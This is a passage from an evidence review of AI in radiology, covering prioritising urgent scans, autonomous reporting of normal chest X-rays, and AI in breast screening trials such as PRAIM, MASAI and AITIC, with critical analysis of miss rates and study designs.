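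*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes two other single-centre studies that looked at what happened after the scan. Petry and colleagues found that the mean hospital stay for patients with a brain haemorrhage was 10.92 days before a hospital introduced Aidoc's software and 9.62 days afterwards. Davis and colleagues reported that time in the emergency department fell from 471 to 425 minutes for one group of patients.

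Length of stay is closer to a patient outcome than reading time, but it is hard to interpret. It falls if patients die sooner, and it depends on beds, staffing and discharge arrangements, which can all change during a study. Petry and colleagues included patients with hip fractures, presumably to check for such general changes.

They also reported a shorter stay for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A pooled analysis in the 2026 review included embolism detectors and found shorter reporting times. Neither result shows that doctors treated embolism sooner or that more patients survived. A hospital that buys an embolism detector should therefore measure the time to treatment.

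### Stroke

The best evidence of faster treatment is for large-vessel stroke. Thrombectomy, which removes the clot through a catheter, works better the sooner it starts. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested detection software in a cluster randomised trial, which randomises groups instead of individual patients. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports that among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the procedure began 11 minutes sooner with the software. The review *Current Stroke Solutions Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the time from hospital arrival to groin puncture as 100 minutes without the software and 88 with it.

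Less rigorous studies had similar results. Field and colleagues compared 262 patients before and after a hospital network installed Viz.ai's stroke software. The time from arrival to puncture fell by 15 minutes at the main centre, and transfers from the smaller hospitals that used the software were 37 minutes faster, according to *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*. In *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 84 patients treated before the same company's software arrived in July 2020 with 138 treated after, and also reported faster treatment. One author works for Viz.ai, and the pandemic could have changed how the hospital worked between the two periods.

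The 2025 meta-analysis *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* pooled 12 studies with 15,595 patients. The time from scan to start of treatment fell by 0.71 standard deviations, and the time from arrival to puncture fell by 0.50. These effects are sizeable, but converting them to minutes requires knowing how much treatment times varied in each study. Pooling also can't remove a bias that the studies share, such as one caused by general improvements in stroke care over the same years.

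Reordering may account for only part of the 11 minutes saved. Viz.ai's software also alerts the stroke team by phone, so the team can start preparing before a radiologist opens the scan. A hospital that only moves the scan up the radiologist's worklist probably won't save as much time.

Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that for every 15 minutes sooner treatment starts, 3.9% of stroke patients have less disability. If the benefit is proportional to the time saved, starting 11 minutes sooner would help about 3 patients in 100. A trial with 243 patients is too small to detect a difference of that size reliably, so the estimated benefit depends on earlier research into treatment times.

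### Chest X-rays

The largest trial of prioritisation found no benefit for the patients it was meant to help. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this trial, LungIMPACT. It included 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested, from five hospital trusts in the English National Health Service (NHS). At each site, the trial randomised the days on which Qure.ai's qXR software flagged suspected abnormalities on the worklist for immediate reading. Whoever reported the X-rays could see the AI's findings every day, so the trial tested prioritisation alone.

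The median time from X-ray to report fell from 47 to 34.1 hours with prioritisation, but the later steps hardly changed. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, and treatment began after a median of 76 days with prioritisation and 72.5 without. Neither these later differences nor the difference in cancer stage at diagnosis was statistically significant.

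The CT figure includes many scans unrelated to the X-ray, so the researchers also analysed only CT scans within 14 days. The median was 8 days in both groups. The result for diagnosis is less precise because it is based on 558 cancers. It is compatible with a time to diagnosis anywhere from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so prioritisation could still bring diagnosis forward by about a week.

Woznitza and colleagues think that the reports didn't come early enough to change what happened next, and that hospitals had too little capacity to arrange follow-up. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Of the 13,347 CT scans in the trial, only 477 were done within 72 hours, split almost evenly between the two groups. Reading an X-ray 13 hours sooner makes little difference if the patient then waits weeks for a CT scan.

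*Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier trial, radioX, that changed the later steps as well. Specially trained radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings straight to a same-day CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, although the trial included only 49 cancers. The trial did not use AI to order the queue. The comparison suggests that a fast report helps when a scanner slot is ready, but it can't separate the effect of the report from that of the slot.

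The same problem affects two before-and-after studies that LungIMPACT reviews. In a Scottish service, the mean time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days after it introduced AI, but the service had also hired another radiologist and a coordinator to guide patients through the tests. At one English trust, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 to 3.6 days during an extensive redesign. A randomised study in Glasgow is still under way.

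After a Spanish hospital introduced AI triage for emergency chest X-rays, referrals to lung specialists fell from 5.5% to 4.2% of X-rays, and CT use stayed about the same, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026*. The study hasn't been peer-reviewed and reports neither reading times nor patient outcomes. It offers some evidence that AI flags need not greatly increase demand for CT, but it doesn't show that the patients who weren't referred were safe.

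The UK government is nevertheless extending chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* promises faster diagnosis and treatment, citing early data in which radiologists took an average of 4 days to analyse scans, compared with 8 days "for the most complex cases previously". These figures compare an average with the hardest cases, and they measure reading time rather than time to diagnosis or treatment. The tools may still help radiologists notice abnormalities, which LungIMPACT didn't test. But the LungIMPACT paper recommends installing them without worklist prioritisation, and a trust would need local evidence to justify adding it.

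### Limits for a reordered queue

The software should be able to move a study up the queue but never down, as vendors often promise. Suppose the AI in the queueing model's worked example also sent the lowest-scoring half of studies to the back of the queue. Their mean wait would be 86 minutes, so an urgent study that the AI wrongly scored as low-risk would wait 36 minutes longer than with no AI. If the AI only moved flagged studies up, that study would wait 4.5 minutes longer.

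For the same reason, a missing flag must never cancel a doctor's urgent mark, and studies a doctor marked as emergencies should stay ahead of those the AI has flagged. Flagged patients lose little by this. In Thompson and colleagues' model, which put emergencies first, the AI saved about as much time when half of all studies were emergencies as when none were.

Even if the AI cannot lower a study's priority, flagged studies can still overtake it, so each unflagged study also needs a maximum wait. Once a study reaches that limit, the worklist should move it ahead of those the AI has flagged. The limit should not be based on the average wait, because some waits are far longer. Even without AI, about 11% of studies in the example wait more than two hours, and about 1.5% wait more than four. A two-hour maximum would therefore promote more studies than the AI flags and remove much of the benefit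 of flagging, while a four-hour maximum would affect only a few studies. If clinicians consider four hours unsafe for that type of scan, the department needs more reading capacity, because reordering cannot make the wait safe for everyone.

The third limit is on the share of studies the AI may flag in a day. In the model, the wait for unflagged studies equals the wait without AI divided by the share of the radiologist's time not spent on flagged studies. In the example, unflagged studies wait 54.5 minutes if the AI flags 10% of studies, 60 minutes at 20% and 75 minutes at 40%. A hospital that accepts an average delay of at most 10 minutes should therefore cap flags at 20% of studies. A busier department would need a lower cap for the same delay.

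Some products could exceed such a cap. Aidoc's 11-finding product could do so if its false alarms rarely fall on the same study. In LungIMPACT, the published counts imply that the software marked an opacity, a pale area on the lung, on at least a fifth of all X-rays. Flags can also take up the radiologist's time. If each one added a minute, the wait for unflagged studies in the example would rise from 54.5 to about 58 minutes, even with 10% of studies flagged.

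The hospital should choose an operating point that normally keeps flags well below the cap. If flags reach the cap anyway, the software should stop reordering the queue automatically but keep flagging suspected bleeds. A named member of staff should then decide which studies move up until someone has found out why there are so many flags.

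## How safe is it to let AI report normal chest X-rays alone?

When AI reports a chest X-ray as normal on its own, no radiologist reads it, whereas prioritisation changes only how soon a radiologist does. Chest X-rays are the obvious place to try autonomous reporting because hospitals take so many and a large share are normal.

In two of the largest recent studies, the AI missed an important finding in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 X-rays it called normal. But those studies relied on radiologists' ordinary reports to identify the misses. When researchers had specialists re-read every image, they found a much higher rate, although they also counted less serious findings.

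### What "normal" means

A normal X-ray may be one with no abnormality, one with no new abnormality, or one with nothing that needs action. If any abnormality counts, a pacemaker or an old rib fracture is enough to make an X-ray abnormal. Lunit, a South Korean company, trained an algorithm on this rule and told it to treat poor positioning and poor image quality as abnormal too. The algorithm correctly picked out 22% of all the X-rays in its tests as normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Can ‘normal filtering’ AI save radiologists time?*

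Reporting "no new abnormality" only makes sense with an earlier image for comparison. It suits patients recovering from surgery, whose X-rays often show expected changes. Nash and colleagues stress that a report on such a patient has to separate stable findings from those that need urgent treatment. Software that doesn't use earlier X-rays can't do this, however accurate it is on a single image.

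Defining "normal" as "nothing that needs action" comes closest to what a referring doctor wants to know, but whether a finding needs action depends on the patient as well as the image. An enlarged heart may be already known in one patient and the first sign of heart failure in another.

*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the definition matters. The researchers ran an older Lunit product on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The product scores ten kinds of abnormality from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated an X-ray as normal if its highest score was low enough. Three chest radiologists read every X-ray and graded the findings by urgency. The table gives the results at the product's default operating point and at a more conservative one.

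| Operating point | X-rays called normal | Of these, with any abnormality | With a clinically relevant or urgent finding | With an urgent finding | Reduction in X-rays to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 314 | 60 (19%) | 15 (5%) | 4 (1.3%) | 15% |
| Default | 753 | 311 (41%) | 109 (14%) | 28 (3.7%) | 36% |

At the conservative setting, the software was wrong about one X-ray in 5 or one in 80, depending on the definition of "normal", even though its output was the same. The definition also limits how much work the software could save. Only 29% of the X-rays had no abnormality. Another 20% had only findings the radiologists considered irrelevant, so a perfect system could have cleared 49% if those counted as normal.

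One of the four urgent findings missed at the conservative setting was a mass at the root of the left lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The software was built to find particular abnormalities rather than to certify that an X-ray is normal, and it checked for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. Schalekamp and colleagues think this may be why it missed the mass. The other three findings were less serious, and one was a nodule that earlier CT scans had shown to be a stable lymph node. The software missed none of the 19 critical findings, such as a collapsed lung, but with so few cases, its true miss rate could have been as high as about 15%.

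### The silent trial in five NHS hospitals

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence, from a 12-month silent trial of Annalise's chest X-ray software at five NHS hospital sites. The software analysed live studies, but the staff treating the patients did not see its output. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult X-rays (20%) as normal. Experts identified 31 clinically significant misses, most of them lesions that were subtle or overlapped with other structures.

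The 0.05% miss rate that Storey and colleagues report is a share of all the X-rays, including the 50,661 that the AI called abnormal, which a radiologist would still read. For a patient whose X-ray the AI calls normal, the risk of an important miss is 31 in 12,422, or about 1 in 400. At these rates, a group of hospitals that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year could expect the AI to report about 20,000 as normal on its own, with about 50 important misses among them.

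The true number may be higher because experts looked for misses only among X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist's report appeared to disagree. To make the comparison, a language-processing program labelled each report as normal or abnormal, and the experts set aside 412 cases in which it had mislabelled the report. If the radiologist and the AI had both missed a tumour, the trial would have counted the X-ray as correctly normal. Schalekamp and colleagues criticised an earlier study for the same design.

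The AI and the radiologist do sometimes both miss a cancer. In LungIMPACT, the English trial of prioritisation, Woznitza and colleagues followed patients until June 2025, so they could see who was later diagnosed with lung cancer. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* gives a median time to diagnosis of 177 days when both had missed the cancer, compared with 38 days when both had called the X-ray abnormal. A radiologist read every image, so these delays don't count against autonomous reporting in particular, but a study without follow-up would not have found them.

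Storey and colleagues' 1 in 400 is not directly comparable with the 5% of AI-normal X-rays in the Dutch study that had a clinically relevant or urgent finding, because the studies differed in their software, patients and threshold for a relevant finding. How each study searched for misses therefore explains only part of the gap. A hospital planning its own trial should still have radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays on which everyone agreed.

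Storey and colleagues conclude that nearly a fifth of X-rays could move down the reporting queue. This is more cautious than leaving them unread, because a radiologist would eventually see each of the 31 missed findings, but those patients would still wait longer for their reports.

### The 2026 review and the Moscow screening study

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 97.8% for abnormal X-rays. They conclude that current systems "are ready to be implemented in clinical practice". This is hard to reconcile with their own rating of the evidence as low in certainty. Only two of the studies were prospective, and five had a high risk of bias.

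The review's estimate of work saved, that AI could sort 42.3% of X-rays without a radiologist, is also unreliable. The review calls this a weighted average, but it is the plain mean of the twelve percentages in the review's table. Some of those percentages are shares of the normal X-rays rather than of all X-rays. For example, the table gives 53% for the Dutch study, although the software there called only 19% of the analysed X-rays normal. In another study in the table, from India, the software sorted 99.8% of a million X-rays as normal and missed a third of the abnormal ones.

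Much of the review's optimism rests on a study from its authors' own Moscow research centre. Vasilev and colleagues applied AI to 575,549 preventive chest X-rays, taken mostly to screen people without symptoms. The AI classified 54.8% as normal, and clinically significant discrepancies occurred in 0.05% of all cases. The review reports 290 misses, about 1 in 1,100 of the X-rays the AI called normal.

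That rate is plausible for screening, where serious disease is rare, but the accuracy figures based on it are not. According to the review's table, the AI flagged about 260,000 X-rays with no false alarms. That would mean 45% of people who had a preventive X-ray had an abnormality, whereas the review's introduction gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that the table counts every flagged X-ray as truly abnormal. If only 1% had been abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 95%, not the 99.9% in the table.

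The second prospective study was at a general hospital in Singapore. According to the review's figures, about 5% of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal were abnormal, about 50 times the Moscow rate. The two studies defined a miss differently, and hospital patients are sicker than people at a routine check-up. A hospital considering autonomous reports for its emergency department or wards therefore can't rely on a miss rate from screening.

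The Moscow researchers also propose running two independent AI products on each X-ray and sending it to a radiologist unless both classify it as normal. They examine the idea further in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026). According to the review, this approach should eliminate clinically significant errors completely. That would be true only if the two products never missed the same lesion, and both are likely to miss subtle ones.

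A second product could still help, because products differ a good deal in what they find. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a comparison of seven products on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients, of whom 1.4% had a diagnosed lung cancer with a visible tumour. The products varied significantly in how well they detected these cancers, so a good result for one product is weak evidence about another.

### How often do radiologists miss something?

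Radiologists also miss findings on chest X-rays, so autonomous reporting should be judged by whether it would add to the errors patients already face. Storey and colleagues' trial can't show this, because it judged the AI against radiologists' reports. Two older Danish studies by Plesner and colleagues compared both AI output and radiologists' reports with a separate reading by specialists.

In the first, published in 2023, the AI detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays and the original radiology reports only 72.3%, according to Vasilev and colleagues. The study used the strictest definition of normal, under which chronic changes and variations in anatomy also count as findings, so radiologists may have seen some of the unreported findings, such as harmless old scars, and left them out. At that sensitivity the AI cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays, or about 8% of all X-rays in the study. Among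 outpatients, it cleared 11.6% of all X-rays, according to *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

The second study, published in 2024, used a looser definition. Two chest radiologists sorted 1,961 X-rays into "remarkable" and "unremarkable", counting clinically insignificant abnormalities as unremarkable. An older version of the Annalise software could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays with its sensitivity set to 99.9%, and 52.7% with it set to 98%. At the lower setting, it could clear about a fifth of all X-rays in the study, more than twice the share in the earlier one, although the patients also differed.

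This study also graded the seriousness of each miss. A radiologist who didn't know the AI's results found that the original reports had missed a clinically significant finding in 3.6% of the remarkable X-rays, excluding the more serious misses graded as critical. According to *Using AI to identify unremarkable chest radiographs for automatic reporting*, the AI made no more critical misses than the reports did when its sensitivity was at least 95.4%. But RSNA reports that the AI's mistakes tended to be more severe than the radiologists', probably because it lacked the clinical context. A hospital that compared only error counts would overlook this difference.

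Audits of radiologists' reports give very different results depending on how thoroughly the auditors check. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used AI to search for discrepancies between 25,104 X-rays and their signed reports. The AI flagged 5,289 cases, and a radiologist employed by its maker, Oxipit, checked them in about three seconds each. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, or 0.1% of all X-rays. Twenty-five of the misses were nodules, which can be early cancers.

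That figure is a minimum, because nobody checked the X-rays the AI did not flag. Topff and colleagues also cite two audits that covered only X-rays radiologists had reported as normal, which found missed abnormalities in 2.4% and 11.3% of them. These rates vary about as widely as the rates for AI, for much the same reasons.

A conservatively set AI therefore plausibly misses important findings no more often than radiologists do on the X-rays it calls normal. Nobody has tested this properly in routine care. A convincing study would have the same experts re-read a sample of X-rays reported as normal by AI and by radiologists, without knowing which had reported each one, and then check cancer registries for the patients' outcomes.

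### Hospitals that use ChestLink

ChestLink, Oxipit's product for reporting normal chest X-rays, has the European certificate. Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses it for preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. The clinic performs about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* describes ChestLink's introduction at Leiden University Medical Centre, a Dutch teaching hospital that performs about 23,000 a year.

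These accounts come from the company and show that hospitals have installed the product, but not how often it misses something. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a test in Birmingham, in which other researchers compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 existing reports, 37,048 of them normal. The test used the hospital's own reports as the standard, so it has the same blind spot as the NHS silent trial.

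Oxipit says each installation begins with an analysis of the hospital's past X-rays and reports, to estimate what share ChestLink could report with high certainty. That is a sensible first step, since the share depends on the patients. The company expects a share of 15% to 40% of daily reporting, but a radiologist's working time would fall by less because, as Schalekamp and colleagues point out, normal X-rays are the quickest to read.

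The radiologists' remaining work could also become harder. Nash and colleagues warn that a list of mostly subtle and complex cases may tire radiologists, and that those who rarely see a normal X-ray may become less sure of what one looks like. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into the list, which would use up part of the time saved.

A polyclinic in Singapore has tried a less drastic arrangement. Since January 2025, its doctors can look at an X-ray the AI has classified as normal and act on it straight away, but a radiologist still reports every X-ray, usually by the next day. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes the programme, which covers 300 to 450 X-rays a month. If the AI misses something, the patient should hear about it within a day or so. The arrangement gives patients most of the benefit of a fast result but doesn't reduce the radiologist's work.

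### Is a chest X-ray only a data point?

At RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025, two chest radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated whether AI should read chest X-rays without a radiologist. Saurabh Jha argued that it should. He compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist checks by hand (Carey, *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*). He sees each as one data point among many, and thinks a radiologist should control the quality of the system instead of confirming every result.

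An AI system that reports chest X-rays is much harder to check than a blood analyser, which weakens the comparison. A laboratory can test its analyser every morning with a sample whose cell count is known, but a chest X-ray has no single correct value, and radiologists haven't even agreed on what counts as normal.

Jha proposed a three-part report for portable X-rays, which staff take at the bedside. It would cover the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether there is a collapsed lung. The doctors treating such a patient usually know the diagnosis and want to know what has changed. An X-ray that a general practitioner requests for a persistent cough is different, because whether the patient has a CT scan at all may depend on the report.

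Research on letting AI report normal X-rays alone mostly concerns this second kind of patient, or people at a check-up. Schalekamp and colleagues excluded bedside X-rays because few are normal and doctors use them to monitor known disease. Jha's argument is therefore strongest for the patients who have been studied least. Even his short report would be difficult for AI to produce. Members of the audience pointed out that it would have to recognise a huge variety of tubes and devices.

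Warren Gefter replied that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to work alone. He gave examples of AI-written reports that described a hip replacement on a chest X-ray or referred to earlier scans that didn't exist. These are serious errors in software that writes free text, but a system that only sorts X-rays and attaches a fixed sentence to the normal ones can't make them.

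Gefter's other main objection was that autonomous normal reports would need continuous, real-time detection of drift, and he said that no sufficiently reliable method exists. The random re-reading that Nash and colleagues suggest would eventually reveal a large fault, but not in real time.

Gefter also conceded that AI does well at identifying X-rays that are normal or show no disease needing action, so the two men were closer on this task than on autonomous reading in general. In an informal poll by the society's bulletin, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. The question was about AI that interprets chest X-rays entirely on its own, so the result doesn't show how many respondents would have accepted a system limited to the clearest normal cases.

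### What the image leaves out

A correct normal report can still mislead the doctor who receives it. Chest X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, so some patients with cancer have X-rays that look normal even to the best reader. A lifelong smoker with weight loss may therefore still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray, but a system that analyses only the image will issue the same report for that patient as for a healthy 25-year-old.

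None of the accuracy studies would count this as an error, since the AI described the image correctly. The harm would come from reassuring a general practitioner who is used to advice in radiologists' reports and might take its absence to mean that no further test is needed.

The simplest remedy is to keep such patients out of the autonomous pathway. Staff or software could check each request for warning signs, such as weight loss or coughing up blood, and send those X-rays to a radiologist whatever the AI's score. This works only if the referring doctor wrote the symptoms down, and requests are often brief. The request form could instead include questions about a few specific symptoms, and X-rays with missing answers could be excluded from autonomous reporting.

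The label that marks the remaining reports as AI-generated should also state that a normal chest X-ray does not rule out lung cancer. Doctors may stop noticing a sentence that appears on every report, so this warning can't replace the check on the request. That check will reduce the number of X-rays the AI can report alone. A hospital should use its own requests to work out how many would be left before it decides whether the saving is worth the risk.

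## How safe is it to let AI report normal screening mammograms alone?

Most women who attend breast screening have no symptoms, and about 97% of their mammograms are normal, according to Vara. Letting AI report normal images alone is therefore better suited to screening than to hospital chest X-rays. The research is also stronger for screening and includes a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. But radiologists read every mammogram in the two best-known studies, PRAIM in Germany and MASAI in Sweden. A Spanish trial, AITIC, came closer to testing autonomous reporting, although radiologists still read every examination as a check.

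The three studies agree quite well on ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. Radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 to 6,000 examinations that the AI had classified as normal or low-risk. With tomosynthesis, which builds a stack of thin slices through the breast from several X-rays, they found about one in 1,000. Autonomous reporting would have missed these cancers.

### Double reading and three ways to reduce it

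European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In Germany, both read the four images independently. If either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the Swedish region that ran MASAI, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment.

The second reading adds fairly little for the work it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a pooled estimate of 0.44 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings. Double reading also misses many cancers. The German programme detected only about 70% between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

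AI can support the two radiologists who read a mammogram, replace one of them, or replace both when the mammogram looks clearly normal. If AI misses a cancer, both radiologists can still find it in the first case, and one can in the second. If no radiologist reads the mammogram, the cancer goes undetected until it causes symptoms or the woman attends her next screening.

### PRAIM: AI that supports two readers

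Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study used software from Vara, a company Bunk co-founded.

The software gave each examination a score from 0 to 1. The developers had set two cut-offs on older German data, one to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and the other to mark about 1.5% as highly suspicious. The normal tag appeared in the worklist before anyone opened the images. For highly suspicious examinations, the software showed an alert, called the safety net, only after a radiologist had read the images and found nothing. The alert gave the location of the suspected cancer, and the radiologist could change the assessment or reject the alert.

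Two radiologists read every examination, including those with the normal tag. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists had to judge the images unaided before an alert showed them what the AI had found.

Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software, so the women were not randomised. An examination was counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. Only one reader used it for 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group. The choice often depended on the tag. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, so easy cases were overrepresented in the AI group.

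Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. They gave most weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The correction greatly changes the results, which the table gives per 1,000 women.

| Measure | AI group, uncorrected | Control group, uncorrected | AI group, corrected | Control group, corrected |
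|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Recalls were clearly higher with AI before the correction and slightly lower after it. The correction is reasonable, and when the researchers tested it on a comparison with no real intervention, the estimated effect was almost zero. But because the claim about recalls depends on this correction, it is weaker than it would be in a randomised trial.

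The extra cancers detected, one per 1,000 women, included about 0.6 per 1,000 that were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never threaten the woman's health. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

### What PRAIM says about reading by no human

PRAIM shows what radiologists found among examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, although it did not test the autonomous use that Vara's certificate covers. In the AI group, the AI tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer.

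Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the normal-tagged examinations. The AI group would have missed those 20 cancers but kept the 204 from the safety net. Its detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read but saved about 43% of their reading time, based on the study's averages, because normal-tagged examinations took 39 seconds each and the others 67.

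More careful readers might have found more than 20 cancers among the examinations that the AI classified as normal in the AI group. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer to report, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 such examinations. At that rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups differed, so this could be chance. But radiologists who trust a normal tag may look less carefully, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag works partly through automation bias.

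The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study, even though cancer would be more than twice as common among them. PRAIM therefore supports giving this kind of AI to two readers, but its estimate for autonomous normal reports only justifies running a trial.

### MASAI: one reader for most women

The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

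The trial reported an early safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, then the full detection results, and finally the cancers that appeared after screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The number of readings fell by 44.2%. Recalls rose from 1,027 to 1,110, but the difference was not statistically significant. The increase in invasive cancers detected was significant, unlike in PRAIM.

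The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening mammogram is reported as clear and before the next round. If one reader had missed cancers that two would have caught, this rate should have risen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women in total.

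The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it narrowly met the limit. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate but could easily have arisen by chance.

MASAI supports replacing the second reader for about nine in ten women, provided that the remaining reader is experienced and sees the AI's scores. The trial used one reading centre and one make of mammography machine, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) concludes that neither MASAI nor a British study in which AI replaced the second reader supports fully autonomous reporting, because a radiologist remained accountable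 in both.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and the AI read the mammograms, and any that the AI flagged went to a consensus conference. AuntMinnie reports that AI alone performed as well as two radiologists, but that result only estimates what the software could have contributed without the two initial readers, because no woman's screening relied on AI alone.

### Low-risk mammograms in MASAI

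In MASAI's early safety analysis, Lång and colleagues report that 30,464 women, about three-quarters of the AI group at that point, had a low-risk score of 1 to 7. A single radiologist read each mammogram in this group and found cancer in six women. Without a human reader, the trial would have missed those six cancers, or 2.5% of the 244 detected in the AI group.

Finding each of the six cancers took about 5,000 readings, or about 100 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Among women with scores of 8 or 9, finding each cancer took 212 readings, or about four hours. A programme short of radiologists might do more good by using the 100 hours elsewhere, for example to shorten the wait for recalled women. If the programme has enough radiologists, autonomous reporting would save money but miss a few cancers.

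A human reader also considers information that isn't in the image. Among women whose mammograms had a single reading, 114 of 440 recalls were due to symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump. As with chest X-rays, patients with symptoms would need a radiologist whatever the AI's score, so radiographers would have to ask every woman about symptoms.

The software also failed to score 306 examinations (0.8%), which went to standard reading. An autonomous system would need the same fallback, so the programme has to keep some double-reading capacity.

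### Simulations in which AI read alone

Researchers simulated AI-only reading on old mammograms before anyone tried it on new ones. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 simulation by Dembrower and colleagues at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, with 547 women who had breast cancer and 6,817 who did not. Women whose AI score fell below a cut-off went into a "no radiologist" stream. The researchers concluded that AI could clear many mammograms without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected, and might halve the human workload.

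A simulation can count only the cancers that someone eventually diagnosed. Its findings also depend on how the researchers chose the cut-off score. If they set it after seeing the results, they can place it just below the lowest-scoring cancer and report no misses, but the next group of women may include a cancer with a lower score. The 2020 simulation used software that is now several generations old, so its result is mainly of historical interest.

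Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, ran a similar simulation on 15,987 stored examinations, AuntMinnie reports. Their AI would also recall women on its own if their scores were very high. They later left automatic recall out of AITIC, their prospective trial.

### AITIC: a protocol with no human reader for low-risk examinations

AITIC compared two ways of reading the same examinations from 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the protocol. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara scored each examination, and those scoring 1 to 7 were classified as normal without human reading. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial's registration, listed by CenterWatch, gave the same cut-off while the trial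 was recruiting, so the researchers did not choose it afterwards to fit the results.

The AI strategy left 19,917 examinations unread by radiologists and cut the number of readings by 63.6%. It detected 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard strategy. But it missed 24 that the standard strategy found. The AI had classified 11 of these as low-risk; most of the 11 were subtle, and nine were on tomosynthesis. The strategy missed the other 13 even though two radiologists read the examinations with AI support.

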